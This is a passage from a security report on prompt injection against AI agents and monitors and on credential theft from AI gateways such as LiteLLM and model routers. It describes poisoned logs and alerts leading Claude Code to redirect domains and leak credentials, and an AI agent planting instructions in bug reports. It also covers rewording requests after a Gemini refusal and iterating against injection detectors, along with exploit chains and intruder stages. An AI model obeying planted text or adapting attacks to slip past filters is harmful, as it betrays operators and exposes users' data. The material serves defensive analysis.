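The 2026 cases are closer to what a monitor faces, because the planted text arrived in logs, alerts and error reports. In August, the security startup Tenet demonstrated a group of attacks on AI agents, which it named Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON hacker conference.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack that begins with a request that Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks. The firewall records the request word for word. When an analyst asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to review the event, the agent reads the planted text, redirects the company's domain to the attacker and reports the problem as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten. In a second attack, a false alert in the monitoring service Datadog led the agent to run a command that gave away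 cloud credentials.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Tenet also sells protection against attacks of this kind, so the nine-in-ten figure needs independent replication. In the first demonstration, the firewall worked correctly and the log gave investigators an accurate record. The attack became possible when the company let an agent that read the log change the company's domain settings.

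Vendors don't always agree that the fault is theirs. Tenet had earlier shown a related attack that used error reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Callahan writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause, which leaves customers to limit what their own agents can do with those error reports.

SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports a sharper dispute over Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data. The security company Noma claimed that a log entry could make Grafana's AI assistant load an outside image and send private data in the image's address, with no action by the user. Grafana Labs replied that the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the log's instructions, even after the assistant had warned about them. Grafana Labs fixed a fault in the program's image display and found no evidence of abuse.

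OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had this problem in its gateway. Some versions before 2026.2.13 logged text from incomplete connection attempts, so a stranger who could reach the gateway could write to its log. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* quotes OpenClaw's advice that the impact is limited if no AI model or other automatic process reads the logs. But OpenClaw can read them itself when troubleshooting. In a test by Eye Security, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert.

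At least one real attempt took place in 2026. *When an AI agent came knocking* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026), which summarizes Datadog's account, describes an AI agent that opened two reports on one of Datadog's public code projects in late February. Datadog used Claude to sort such reports. The agent planted text instructing Claude to relabel every report, give the attacker a role in approving code changes, and send a story to the company's chat service. Claude identified the manipulation and sorted the reports as usual.

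### How well models tell data from instructions

Claude recognized planted text at Datadog, and OpenClaw did in Eye Security's test, but Claude Code followed it in most of Tenet's attempts. The wording may explain part of the difference. The planted instructions at Datadog had little to do with sorting a report, while Tenet's false alert looked like a request for a diagnostic check that an agent investigating an error might reasonably run. EchoLeak's email also looked like ordinary office business.

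Developers can train a model to put its operator's instructions first. They can also mark outside text with labels, as Reddy and Gujral suggest, and tell the model not to obey anything between them. The labels show the model which text came from outside, but the model still has to act on them every time. Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. Small monitors may do worse than larger ones, as small models did in the prompt-extraction tests.

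A refusal can help an attacker improve the next attempt. Gemini rejected Tenable's first attempt to misuse the browsing tool, so Tenable studied the reasoning Gemini displayed, reworded the request and succeeded. In a laboratory, Tenet had one AI agent attack another and used each refusal to find wording the target would accept. Defences that stop a fixed set of attacks generally do much worse against an attacker who can keep adapting. Adapting is harder for someone who plants text in the support company's log, because they may never see whether it worked. But if they know which model the company uses, they can test attacks on their own copy or account.

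An *injection detector* is a separate model that screens text before the main one reads it. Willison distrusts vendors who advertise that theirs catches 95% of attacks, and calls that a failing grade in web security. Suppose the figure is accurate and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 64% for 20 attempts. If the attacker has found a wording that the detector always misses, one attempt is enough.

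Detectors offer more protection when a detected attempt has consequences for the attacker. If the support company closes an account at the first detection, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting anything past the detector from that account. So a detector is more useful for refund claims, which come from customers with accounts and orders, than for a web log that anyone can write to anonymously. The detector also has to avoid flagging honest messages. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the company's 50,000 daily conversations, the staff would have 500 false alarms to review each day.

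Training and detectors make successful attacks rarer and sometimes alert the company to them. Hidden instructions can still get through, so an operator also has to limit what private information the monitor holds or where its output can go.

### Monitors that have no tools

Hidden instructions arguably matter little for a monitor that can't take actions. In Tenet's tests, the damage came from agents with the authority to change settings and run commands, whereas a monitor that only writes text can't redirect a domain.

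A model without tools can't act directly, but the text it writes can still disclose a great deal. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send an email by itself. It leaked data because the program that displayed its answer automatically loaded an image. If the support company's nightly summary appears on a page that loads images, the summarizer can leak a customer's address the same way, even though it has no tools.

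Another model may also act on what the monitor writes. In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, an AI agent called Seer read a planted error report and repeated the attacker's false repair as its own recommendation. A programming agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Passing through Seer made the text more dangerous because the programming agent had less reason to doubt Seer's recommendation than a stranger's error report. The support company would face the same risk if it let a model with access to its refund system act on the nightly summary.

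The objection is much stronger for a monitor that returns only a verdict, because planted text can get very little information out of it at a time. But the company may still pay a fraudulent claim because the claim contains instructions for the monitor to approve it.

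## Credentials: how gateway software has given up its keys

Attackers can take a gateway's keys through ordinary software flaws, without deceiving a model. Most of the public evidence concerns LiteLLM, which is very widely used. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, though automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so far fewer organisations run it. In 2026 LiteLLM had five kinds of failure that could expose credentials, none of them unique to its design.

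### What a gateway holds, and where

Most of a gateway's secrets are *bearer credentials*, which work for whoever holds them. If a thief uses the support company's provider key from another country, the model company can't tell from the key that its customer didn't send the request. Check Point, a security company that studied LiteLLM, says in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that the keys give billable access with no further check.

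| Credential | Where it is kept | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Master key | The gateway's settings, and the memory of the running program | Create virtual keys and change the configuration |
| Database address, including a password | The gateway's settings | Read the gateway's records, and perhaps change them, from any machine the database accepts |
| Provider keys | The settings in plain text, or the database in encrypted form | Use the model companies' services at the owner's expense |
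| Virtual keys | The applications that use them, with a record of each in the database | Use the gateway within that key's limits |

Operators often supply these settings as environment variables, which are values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. These usually include the encryption secret. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that an intruder who has both that secret and the database can recover the provider keys.

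The gateway's spending limits don't apply to a stolen provider key, because the thief calls the model company directly. The thief can then spend as much as the model company allows, rather than being limited to a virtual key's budget of, for example, $50.

### A poisoned package

On 24 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Both versions contained code for stealing credentials.

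The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code and that TeamPCP had compromised several days earlier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe what they believe happened next (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could therefore read the passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM.

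The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.7 was inside the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python loads whenever it starts, and NHS Digital warned that the code therefore ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

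The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while NHS Digital says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The longer figure fits the other evidence better. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the theft at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, when a bug in the malicious code made it copy itself until their system crashed. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

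Companies that ran LiteLLM's official container image (a copy of the gateway packaged with everything it needs to run) were not affected, because the image uses fixed versions of its components. The theft mainly threatened developers and build systems that installed the latest version from PyPI, sometimes without the developers' knowledge, because another package required LiteLLM.

The number of victims is uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) estimates that over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines were affected, but it is an AI-generated summary that the OECD does not endorse as its official view. These totals don't show how many victims lost a credential that somebody then used. An often-quoted figure of 10,000 automated workflows belongs to the earlier compromise of Trivy, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply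 chain attack compromises thousands*.

Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, reports that the security company Wiz saw attackers testing some of the stolen credentials and exploring the accounts these gave access to, in some cases within 24 hours. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Installing it stopped the theft, but attackers could still use the credentials they already had, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine.

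### A database query that ran before login

From version 1.81.16 until 1.83.7, one of LiteLLM's checks on virtual keys put the caller's text directly into the command it sent to the database. An attacker could send text, in place of a key, that the database would treat as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after the language that such databases use, and the LiteLLM flaw is CVE-2026-42208. (A CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue.)

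Programmers can remove this flaw completely, unlike prompt injection, because databases let them pass a value separately from the command.

The attacker needed no account because the flaw was in the authentication check itself. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208*, an attacker could read the gateway's database and might have been able to change it. At the support company, that would expose the records of its 40 virtual keys and the encrypted provider keys. If the company stored its log in the same database, the attacker could also read 1.5 million conversations.

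Attackers were using the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure in April, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). A company that installs updates monthly would probably still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

In late March, Dholakia and Jaff had said that they had so far found no way to attack the gateway without logging in. The flaw was already present in 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the package theft, and in the clean 1.83.0 release. The March review had looked for the thieves' code, and a release without that code can still have a serious flaw.

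### A connection test that ran commands

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM let users test such a tool before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied, with the gateway's permissions.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) quotes LiteLLM's explanation that the test required a valid key but did not check the key's role. Anyone with an ordinary virtual key could therefore run programs on the gateway and use them to read its settings, memory and database, which together hold all the credentials in the table above.

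A flaw in Starlette, the software library LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, made this worse. The flaw, CVE-2026-48710, let an attacker get past the login check. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could combine the two flaws to take control of the gateway without any key.

LiteLLM's developers fixed their part in version 1.83.7, and Starlette's developers fixed theirs in 1.0.1. On 8 June, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal civilian agencies had until 22 June to deal with it.

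### A missing permission check

An administrator can change LiteLLM's configuration while it is running. Before version 1.83.0, the function that did this checked that the caller was logged in but not that they were an administrator (CVE-2026-35029). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could read files on the server, replace the administrator's password, or make the gateway load the attacker's own code. The record lists no setting that would have fixed the flaw, so operators who couldn't upgrade could only give keys to fewer people.

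Check Point published a detailed analysis on 13 October 2026, more than six months after the fix. Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA* describes attacks that Check Point's researchers demonstrated, but no attacks on real companies.

Obsidian Security found another route from ordinary user to administrator, using several flaws that LiteLLM had fixed by version 1.83.14. An operator can't find such flaws by reading a list of roles, because the list shows only what each user is supposed to be able to do. Check Point recommends logging in with a limited account and testing what it can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

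### Requests sent to an attacker's server

CVE-2026-59823, a flaw in LiteLLM, let a user change a request's destination while the gateway still attached the company's provider key, so an attacker could have the key sent to their own server. This is a clear case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the gateway used its own authority to send a request to an address the user chose. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.9, released on 17 April.

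LiteLLM had dealt with the same problem before. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) describes a flaw in version 1.38.10 that let a caller choose the address. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the 2024 fix rejected requests that named an address but checked only the top level of the request. A caller could still put an address in a nested part, and on some functions this worked until the 1.83 series.

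Another such flaw was published on 2 September 2026, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377*. LiteLLM's checks still missed some ways of writing the same request, according to a record kept by NixOS, a Linux distribution. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 contain the fixes. Press reports in October still repeated Check Point's advice to install 1.83.9 or later, but a company that chose 1.83.9 would still have been exposed.

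Blocking each newly discovered form of the request is unlikely to be enough. A better design would tie each provider key to the address of the company that issued it, so that the gateway drops the key whenever the address changes. An attacker who redirected a request would then receive no key.

### Severity scores

Security databases rate flaws out of 10 under a standard called CVSS. Two versions of the standard are in use, so one flaw can have two official scores. OSV gives the 2024 redirect flaw 7.5 under version 3 and 8.7 under version 4. The two versions may also explain why Averlon lists the database injection at 9.8 while The Hacker News gives it 9.3.

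Severity labels in press reports can differ from CVSS ratings. ITPro calls both flaws that Check Point described "critical", but in CVSS that word applies only to scores of 9.0 and above. OSV lists the missing permission check at 8.7, which is high, and TechRadar lists the redirect flaw at 5.3, which is medium.

The severity score of 5.3 looks low for a flaw that lets an attacker obtain provider keys. An operator deciding how quickly to upgrade would do better to consider who can reach the affected function and which credentials they could then read. Fixing the redirect flaw can wait a few days if only five trusted employees can reach the gateway, but it is more urgent if 40 applications run by different teams can, because an attacker could get in through any of them.

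### One compromised gateway, stage by stage

In August 2026, Microsoft described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that it had investigated. It has high confidence that the intruder exploited a gateway exposed to the internet, and it considers the evidence consistent with the connection-test flaw combined with the Starlette one. Microsoft divides what followed into six stages:

1. The intruder read the gateway's environment variables, picked out anything that looked like a key, token or password, and sent it to a server they controlled. Their code had three ways of sending it, in case one failed.
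2. They downloaded more programs and disguised them as ordinary system services.
3. They checked what permissions they had and searched for software left by other intruders.
4. They prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed rival mining software's scheduled tasks.
5. They used the stolen database address to open the gateway's database, and copied its records of models and virtual keys.
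6. They gave themselves a permanent way to log in, set their programs to restart, and made some files hard to delete.

The intruder stole the credentials before running the mining software, which would slow the machine down. An administrator who notices the mining could easily mistake it for the whole attack, delete the software and leave the stolen keys in use.

The copied database records could have included encrypted provider keys, and the intruder may already have taken the decryption secret in the first stage.

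Microsoft found a different method at an organisation running RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents. The intruder had altered the program to copy each provider key as an administrator entered it. If the organisation had replaced its keys without cleaning the machine, the intruder would have received the new ones too. The safe order is to revoke the old keys immediately and enter new ones only on a rebuilt system.

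Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", among the few systems whose compromise would put everything else at risk. It also recommends keeping keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. This would have made the first stage harder, although an intruder who controls the gateway could still fetch the keys from the store.

### What attackers try on decoy gateways

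A *honeypot* is a decoy that looks like a real system. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost any request it receives comes from someone scanning or attacking.

Zenity Labs ran decoy LiteLLM gateways and reports the activity it recorded between 7 April and 1 June 2026. It counted 2,721 requests from 21 internet addresses:

| What the request tried to do | Requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
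| Make the gateway's connection test send a secret to an outside server | 2,704 | 19 |
| Redirect an ordinary model request, mostly towards the service that gives cloud machines their credentials | 16 | 1 |
| Store a false address in a model's configuration | 1 | 1 |

Zenity concludes that all 2,704 requests in the top row came from one automated tool, so the large number doesn't mean there were many attackers. Every request gave the same false browser name, and each address appeared on only one day, typically sending exactly 159 requests.

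Each of those requests asked the gateway to test a connection to the attacker's server using the gateway's master key. Zenity replayed one against its own copy of LiteLLM 1.74.0, and the receiving server got the master key. Versions 1.81.0 and 1.82.0 could also leak secrets this way, but version 1.83.14, from 27 April, rejected the request.

The captured request works only if the operator has set no master key or has kept the example key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. The attacker therefore has little use for the master key itself, which either doesn't exist or is already public. The tool was probably looking for gateways that would accept the request, from which the attacker could take provider keys by the same method.

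Official sources treat this weakness as much less serious. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026) describes a closely related flaw in the same connection test and treats it as a matter of extra protection, because only a privileged user can exploit it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of just 2.1 under CVSS version 4. That rating is fair for a gateway with a strong master key, but not for one without a master key, where anyone has the access of a privileged user.

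Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers a broader set of decoys, including LiteLLM and several programs for building AI agents. It describes attacks but doesn't count them. Some attackers used the connection-test flaw to install mining software, and their program answered the test correctly so that it appeared to succeed. Others exploited CVE-2026-59822, a flaw that made LiteLLM's tool gateway treat a caller with an invalid key as a user with no restrictions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists 1.84.0 as the fixed version.

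Wiz also saw intruders read the master key from the running program's memory. General-purpose credential-stealing tools search files, and this key wasn't in a file. Whoever wrote the intruders' code knew LiteLLM well enough to know where to find the key, which suggests that attackers now think gateways are worth building special tools for.

Both companies sell security products, but their main findings agree with CISA's listing and Microsoft's investigation. The decoys can't show how often such attacks succeed. They were deliberately exposed to the internet, and a gateway reachable only from a company's own network would receive little or none of this traffic.

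### Why an upgrade doesn't remove an intruder

An intruder who gains administrator rights no longer needs a flaw in the software, because they can misuse its documented features. The name LLM Heist refers to this kind of misuse.

At the support company, such an intruder could create a 41st virtual key with no spending limit. They could add their own server to the places that receive copies of the log, and the gateway would send them every new conversation. They could also change the address for one of the models. The gateway would be working as designed, and customers would still receive answers.

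Upgrading fixes the vulnerability but leaves these changes in place, because upgrades are designed to preserve the configuration. The company also has to change the master key, cancel every virtual key that nobody can account for, and compare the model addresses, log destinations and monitors with a copy saved before the break-in. Without such a copy, it may not be able to tell which settings the intruder added.

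It can be hard to distinguish a feature from a flaw. LiteLLM lets certain users write their own monitors as program code, and in CVE-2026-59821 that code could read the gateway's secrets. LiteLLM's advisory scored the flaw 2.1, presumably because the user already had to be privileged. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it 7.2 because the code gives complete control of the gateway. Red Hat's score is more useful to most companies, because an administrator's password could be stolen.

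### Whether to keep the keys in one place

A central gateway is useful mainly because it reduces the number of copies of each important key. Without one, the support company might put 120 copies in use by giving three provider keys to each of 40 applications. To replace a stolen key, its staff would have to find and update 40 copies instead of the one stored in the gateway. A gateway also lets them give each application its own budget, see which one caused a jump in spending, and cut it off without disturbing the rest.

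Suppose each application has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the 40 suffers a break-in is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If every application holds the shared provider keys, the company has a 33% chance of losing them each year. A gateway would protect the keys better as long as its own yearly chance of a break-in stayed below 33%, which it should.

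But a break-in at the gateway does more damage, because it can expose all three provider keys, every team's access and every application's conversations at once. Boris Cipot of the security company Black Duck says in Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* that attackers may find this software easier to target than the model companies behind it.

The company can also avoid sharing keys by giving each application its own, if the model company will issue separate keys with separate spending limits. No single system then holds all the keys, so one break-in exposes only one application's keys. This suits an organisation with two or three applications. With 40 applications and three model companies, somebody has to manage 120 keys, and people who do that by hand tend to leave old ones active.

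Keys spread across applications are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because the applications often use the same software. In the March theft, for example, a team that had installed its own copy of LiteLLM from PyPI could lose its credentials, while a company running the official gateway image was safe. The April flaws, by contrast, gave attackers a way into the central gateway.

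For a company the size of the support company, the gateway is probably worth having, on a few conditions. Only the company's own network should be able to reach it. The company should also set spending limits with the model companies, since a thief with a provider key never meets the gateway's limits. (Short-lived keys reduce the risk further, as the section on minimal privilege explains.)

The hardest condition is keeping the software up to date. Between 30 March and early September, the fixes for the flaws described here arrived in at least seven successive releases. More fixes will probably follow, because researchers are looking for flaws. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) notes that Pwn2Own, a contest for finding unknown flaws, made LiteLLM one of its targets this year. Wiz warns that attackers start using a flaw as soon as its fix appears in the public code, sometimes before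 the flaw has a CVE number. A company that can't install an urgent update within a day or two should either pay someone else to run its gateway, which means trusting that operator with the traffic, or keep fewer keys in it.

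## Gateways run by other companies: who can read and change the traffic

If the support company pays another firm to run its gateway, it no longer has to install urgent updates itself. But that firm's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems, could then read 50,000 customer conversations a day. The firm may also pass the text to other companies. OpenRouter, for example, forwards its customers' requests to a pool of outside providers. These include *hosting providers*, which run AI models on their own machines, often models developed by others.

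### Why encryption doesn't keep the gateway out

A commercial gateway, like one that a company runs itself, decrypts each request and opens a second connection to a provider. The application checks only the gateway's certificate, which shows that the application has reached the gateway's address. The gateway checks the provider's certificate, so the application has to trust the gateway about where it sent the text.

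In principle, the application could encrypt each message so that only the model company could read it. But then the gateway couldn't do much of what its customers pay for. It has to read a request before it can run a monitor on it, or translate it into another company's format when the first company's model fails.

Replies have a similar problem. A model company could attach a digital signature, a code that it computes from the text with a secret key, and the application would notice if anyone had altered the reply. But gateways also alter replies for good reasons, such as masking a card number, and the signature check would fail then too. (The section on isolation describes a router that can prove what code it runs.)

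If the operator of a commercial gateway calls the model companies from its own accounts, the support company can replace its three provider keys with one key to the gateway, which leaves it fewer secrets to protect. The main things that could then be exposed are the conversations, including any passwords people type into them.

### Dishonest operators and honest ones

A gateway can expose a customer's text because an intruder broke into its systems or because a dishonest operator took the text on purpose. The customer loses the same data either way. An honest operator that learns of an intruder can remove them and tell its customers which requests the intruder copied. Warning a dishonest operator only helps it hide the theft, so the customer has to stop using the gateway.

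A promise to store nothing also protects users more when the gateway's operator is honest. If the operator keeps the promise, someone who breaks into the gateway can't copy conversations from before the break-in.

Some cases fall in between, where an operator steals nothing but doesn't deliver what it sold. The model swaps that Lin and colleagues found may be examples.

A dishonest operator can misuse a customer's traffic in several ways:

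- It can copy secrets from the traffic and use them elsewhere. The application still receives the correct reply, so nothing looks wrong.
- It can rewrite the commands in a reply to an AI agent.
- It can change only the name of a software package that the agent was about to install. The command still looks normal, and a rule that permits installations would let it through.
- It can behave well most of the time and attack only under certain conditions, such as after a customer has sent many requests. A short test would then find nothing.

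### A test of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues looked for malicious behaviour in 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They planted credentials to see whether anyone would use them. ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarizes the results:

| What the researchers found | Routers | Share of the 428 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands added to the traffic | 9 | 2.1% |
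| Triggers that delayed an attack | 2 | 0.5% |
| Access to the planted AWS credentials | 17 | 4.0% |
| Ability to empty a private cryptocurrency wallet | 1 | 0.2% |

One router may appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added up. ThreatCluster also describes 28 routers as malicious, but that is the number of paid routers in the test.

These are percentages of the routers on a list, not of the world's traffic. More than nine in ten of the routers were free, so the results are weak evidence about the large commercial gateways that companies normally consider. They are more relevant to a programmer looking for free access. Someone who tried ten routers picked at random from the list would have about a 19% chance of using at least one that added harmful commands.

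The true number of malicious routers could be higher, because a router that waits long enough before attacking will pass the test. There could also be fewer dishonest operators than the table suggests, because an intruder in an honest operator's system could have used the planted credentials.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The planted credentials were *canaries*, unique fake secrets whose use proves that someone read the place where they were put. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with canaries in about two million AI prompts. HD Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company.

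Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the canaries included web links, passwords and keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded all activity.

Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so even one use meant that someone had read that prompt or a copy of it. Dragos could then look up which model the prompt was for, which router carried it and which privacy setting it had.

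Two other explanations are unconvincing. Nobody could realistically guess a long random key. Theft of Dragos's own list of canaries doesn't fit well either, because that list would have contained keys sent to every provider at every date, while the keys in the largest theft had all gone to one provider within a few short periods.

Dragos also tried to find out which companies handled each prompt. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. When a router received an error from the next company in the chain, the router added its own error around it, and the layers showed the order of the companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it couldn't identify on several hundred of them.

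### Thefts at three hosting providers

Dragos found evidence that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, starting in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers obtained a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, once each, in late October. The attackers took every request Dragos sent during those periods.

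The provider had rejected some of those requests before any model processed them, so Dragos thinks the attackers copied requests as they arrived at the provider. This isn't certain, because an intruder could have obtained the same keys from a log that included rejected requests. If Dragos is right, requiring the provider to delete text after processing it couldn't have protected these requests.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They searched the AWS accounts for files and more secrets, tried to turn on the AI models that AWS rents out, and tried to create their own users so they could return. In all, they made tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* adds that people were still using planted keys and links in the week before its report.

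One attacker used secrets from two of the providers together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. Dragos infers from this that the attacker had broken into both providers. An attacker who had broken into a supplier that both providers used could have produced the same pattern.

The providers handled these prompts alongside real customers' requests. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests as well. A real AWS key in one of those requests would have put the customer's account at risk.

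### Resellers who read what they carried

Dragos also found people who sold access to AI models on an open marketplace at the lowest price, turned on request logging, and collected and read the prompts that came through. Cybernews notes that this required no flaw in the marketplace's software, because logging was a standard feature.

Some of these sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the machines those passwords were supposed to open.

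A reseller can obtain other people's conversations cheaply by underbidding other providers. If it lost a tenth of a cent on each of the support company's 50,000 daily conversations, it could read them all for $50 a day. Software that automatically chooses the cheapest provider would send the traffic to that reseller.

Even if the support company never used such a marketplace itself, its traffic might pass through one without its knowledge. Dragos found one router that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to one. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped.

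### Requests marked for no retention

*Zero data retention* is a provider's promise not to keep prompts or replies after it has processed a request. Customers can often turn on a setting that requires the gateway to send their requests only to providers that have made this promise. In two of the three thefts, some of the stolen requests had this setting turned on. Moore said the setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside the system.

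Dragos also reports on an unnamed Chinese AI company. Between July and October, the company's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of requests marked for zero retention or no data collection, so those settings gave no visible protection.

If a link in a prompt is visited within seconds, a system has read the prompt, but it might have opened the link while preparing an answer. A visit several days later shows that somebody kept the link. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports such late visits to links from requests sent with the zero-retention setting.

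The clearest evidence that prompts were stored is a link that someone posted in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest.

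The same company's systems also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosting providers, which resold access to the company's models. A customer that had chosen an American host to keep its data out of China could not have told from the replies that the text had gone there anyway.

The setting works only if every company in the chain respects it, and a company that ignores it can still return a perfectly good answer. (The section on logs examines what providers promise to keep and delete.)

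### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew 125 *endpoints* (addresses at which providers offer models) from its zero-retention service, some of them as a precaution. According to Network Security Magazine, the endpoints must pass a check before they can return.

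ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both relied on the technology site BleepingComputer, so they don't confirm each other. KBY Technologies and Network Security Magazine say that OpenRouter had named nobody. BleepingComputer's report appeared a day after OpenRouter's announcement, which may explain the difference. ENTER.CO also says that OpenRouter will use Dragos's test permanently.

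All three companies have published explanations:

| Company | What it says happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some requests to three models in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and obtained application credentials | Requests to one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
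| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax's own service | Some requests for MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November |

After an incident involving a third party, a fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests. ENTER.CO reports that all four companies are tightening their controls and advising affected customers to replace any secrets their prompts may have contained.

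Dragos has not named the three hosting providers where it found thefts, and they may not be Phala, Together AI and Novita. Phala's dates fit the theft in late October, and Together AI's period includes mid-July, when the earliest theft began, but both matches are guesses. Novita describes misdirected traffic and does not mention an intruder.

The explanations also show that choosing an honest provider would have done little to protect a customer. Together AI and Phala describe intruders, and Novita describes its own mistake, which lasted more than five months. On these accounts, nobody at the three companies intended to disclose anything.

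OpenRouter says the tests revealed no breach of its own systems. The largest theft gives this some support, because all the stolen keys were in prompts sent to a single provider. A thief copying everything that passed through a router should also have taken keys from prompts sent to other providers. But a thief inside a router could copy only the requests bound for one provider, so the pattern doesn't rule out a breach.

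### What canaries can't show

A canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. Suppose a thief copies every prompt but tries only one in every hundred keys, chosen at random. If *n* of the stolen prompts contain canaries, the chance that the thief uses none of them is

0.99ⁿ

The thief has about a 60% chance of going unnoticed with 50 canaries and about a 5% chance with 300. Sending so many prompts helped Dragos find thefts that the providers had missed.

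Planting more canary keys doesn't help detect a thief who never tries one. A competitor might copy the support company's prompts to learn how its assistant works, and a blackmailer might want only the customers' complaints. Neither has any reason to log in to an AWS account, so even two million canary keys might not reveal the theft. Planted links would reveal only the thieves who opened them.

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out theft at the providers whose canaries nobody used. It also doesn't show how common such theft is. It found thefts at three hosting providers, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many providers Dragos tested and how many prompts each received. Techno-Science notes that the results don't show that every AI provider discloses conversations.

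Canaries are also better at proving that someone read a prompt than at showing where. If a canary passes through a gateway, an unidentified system and a hosting provider before a stranger uses it, any of the three could have leaked it, as could another company that later received a copy. Dragos can narrow this down by comparing routes. If canaries leak from every route that includes a particular host and from no others, that host or something behind it is probably responsible.

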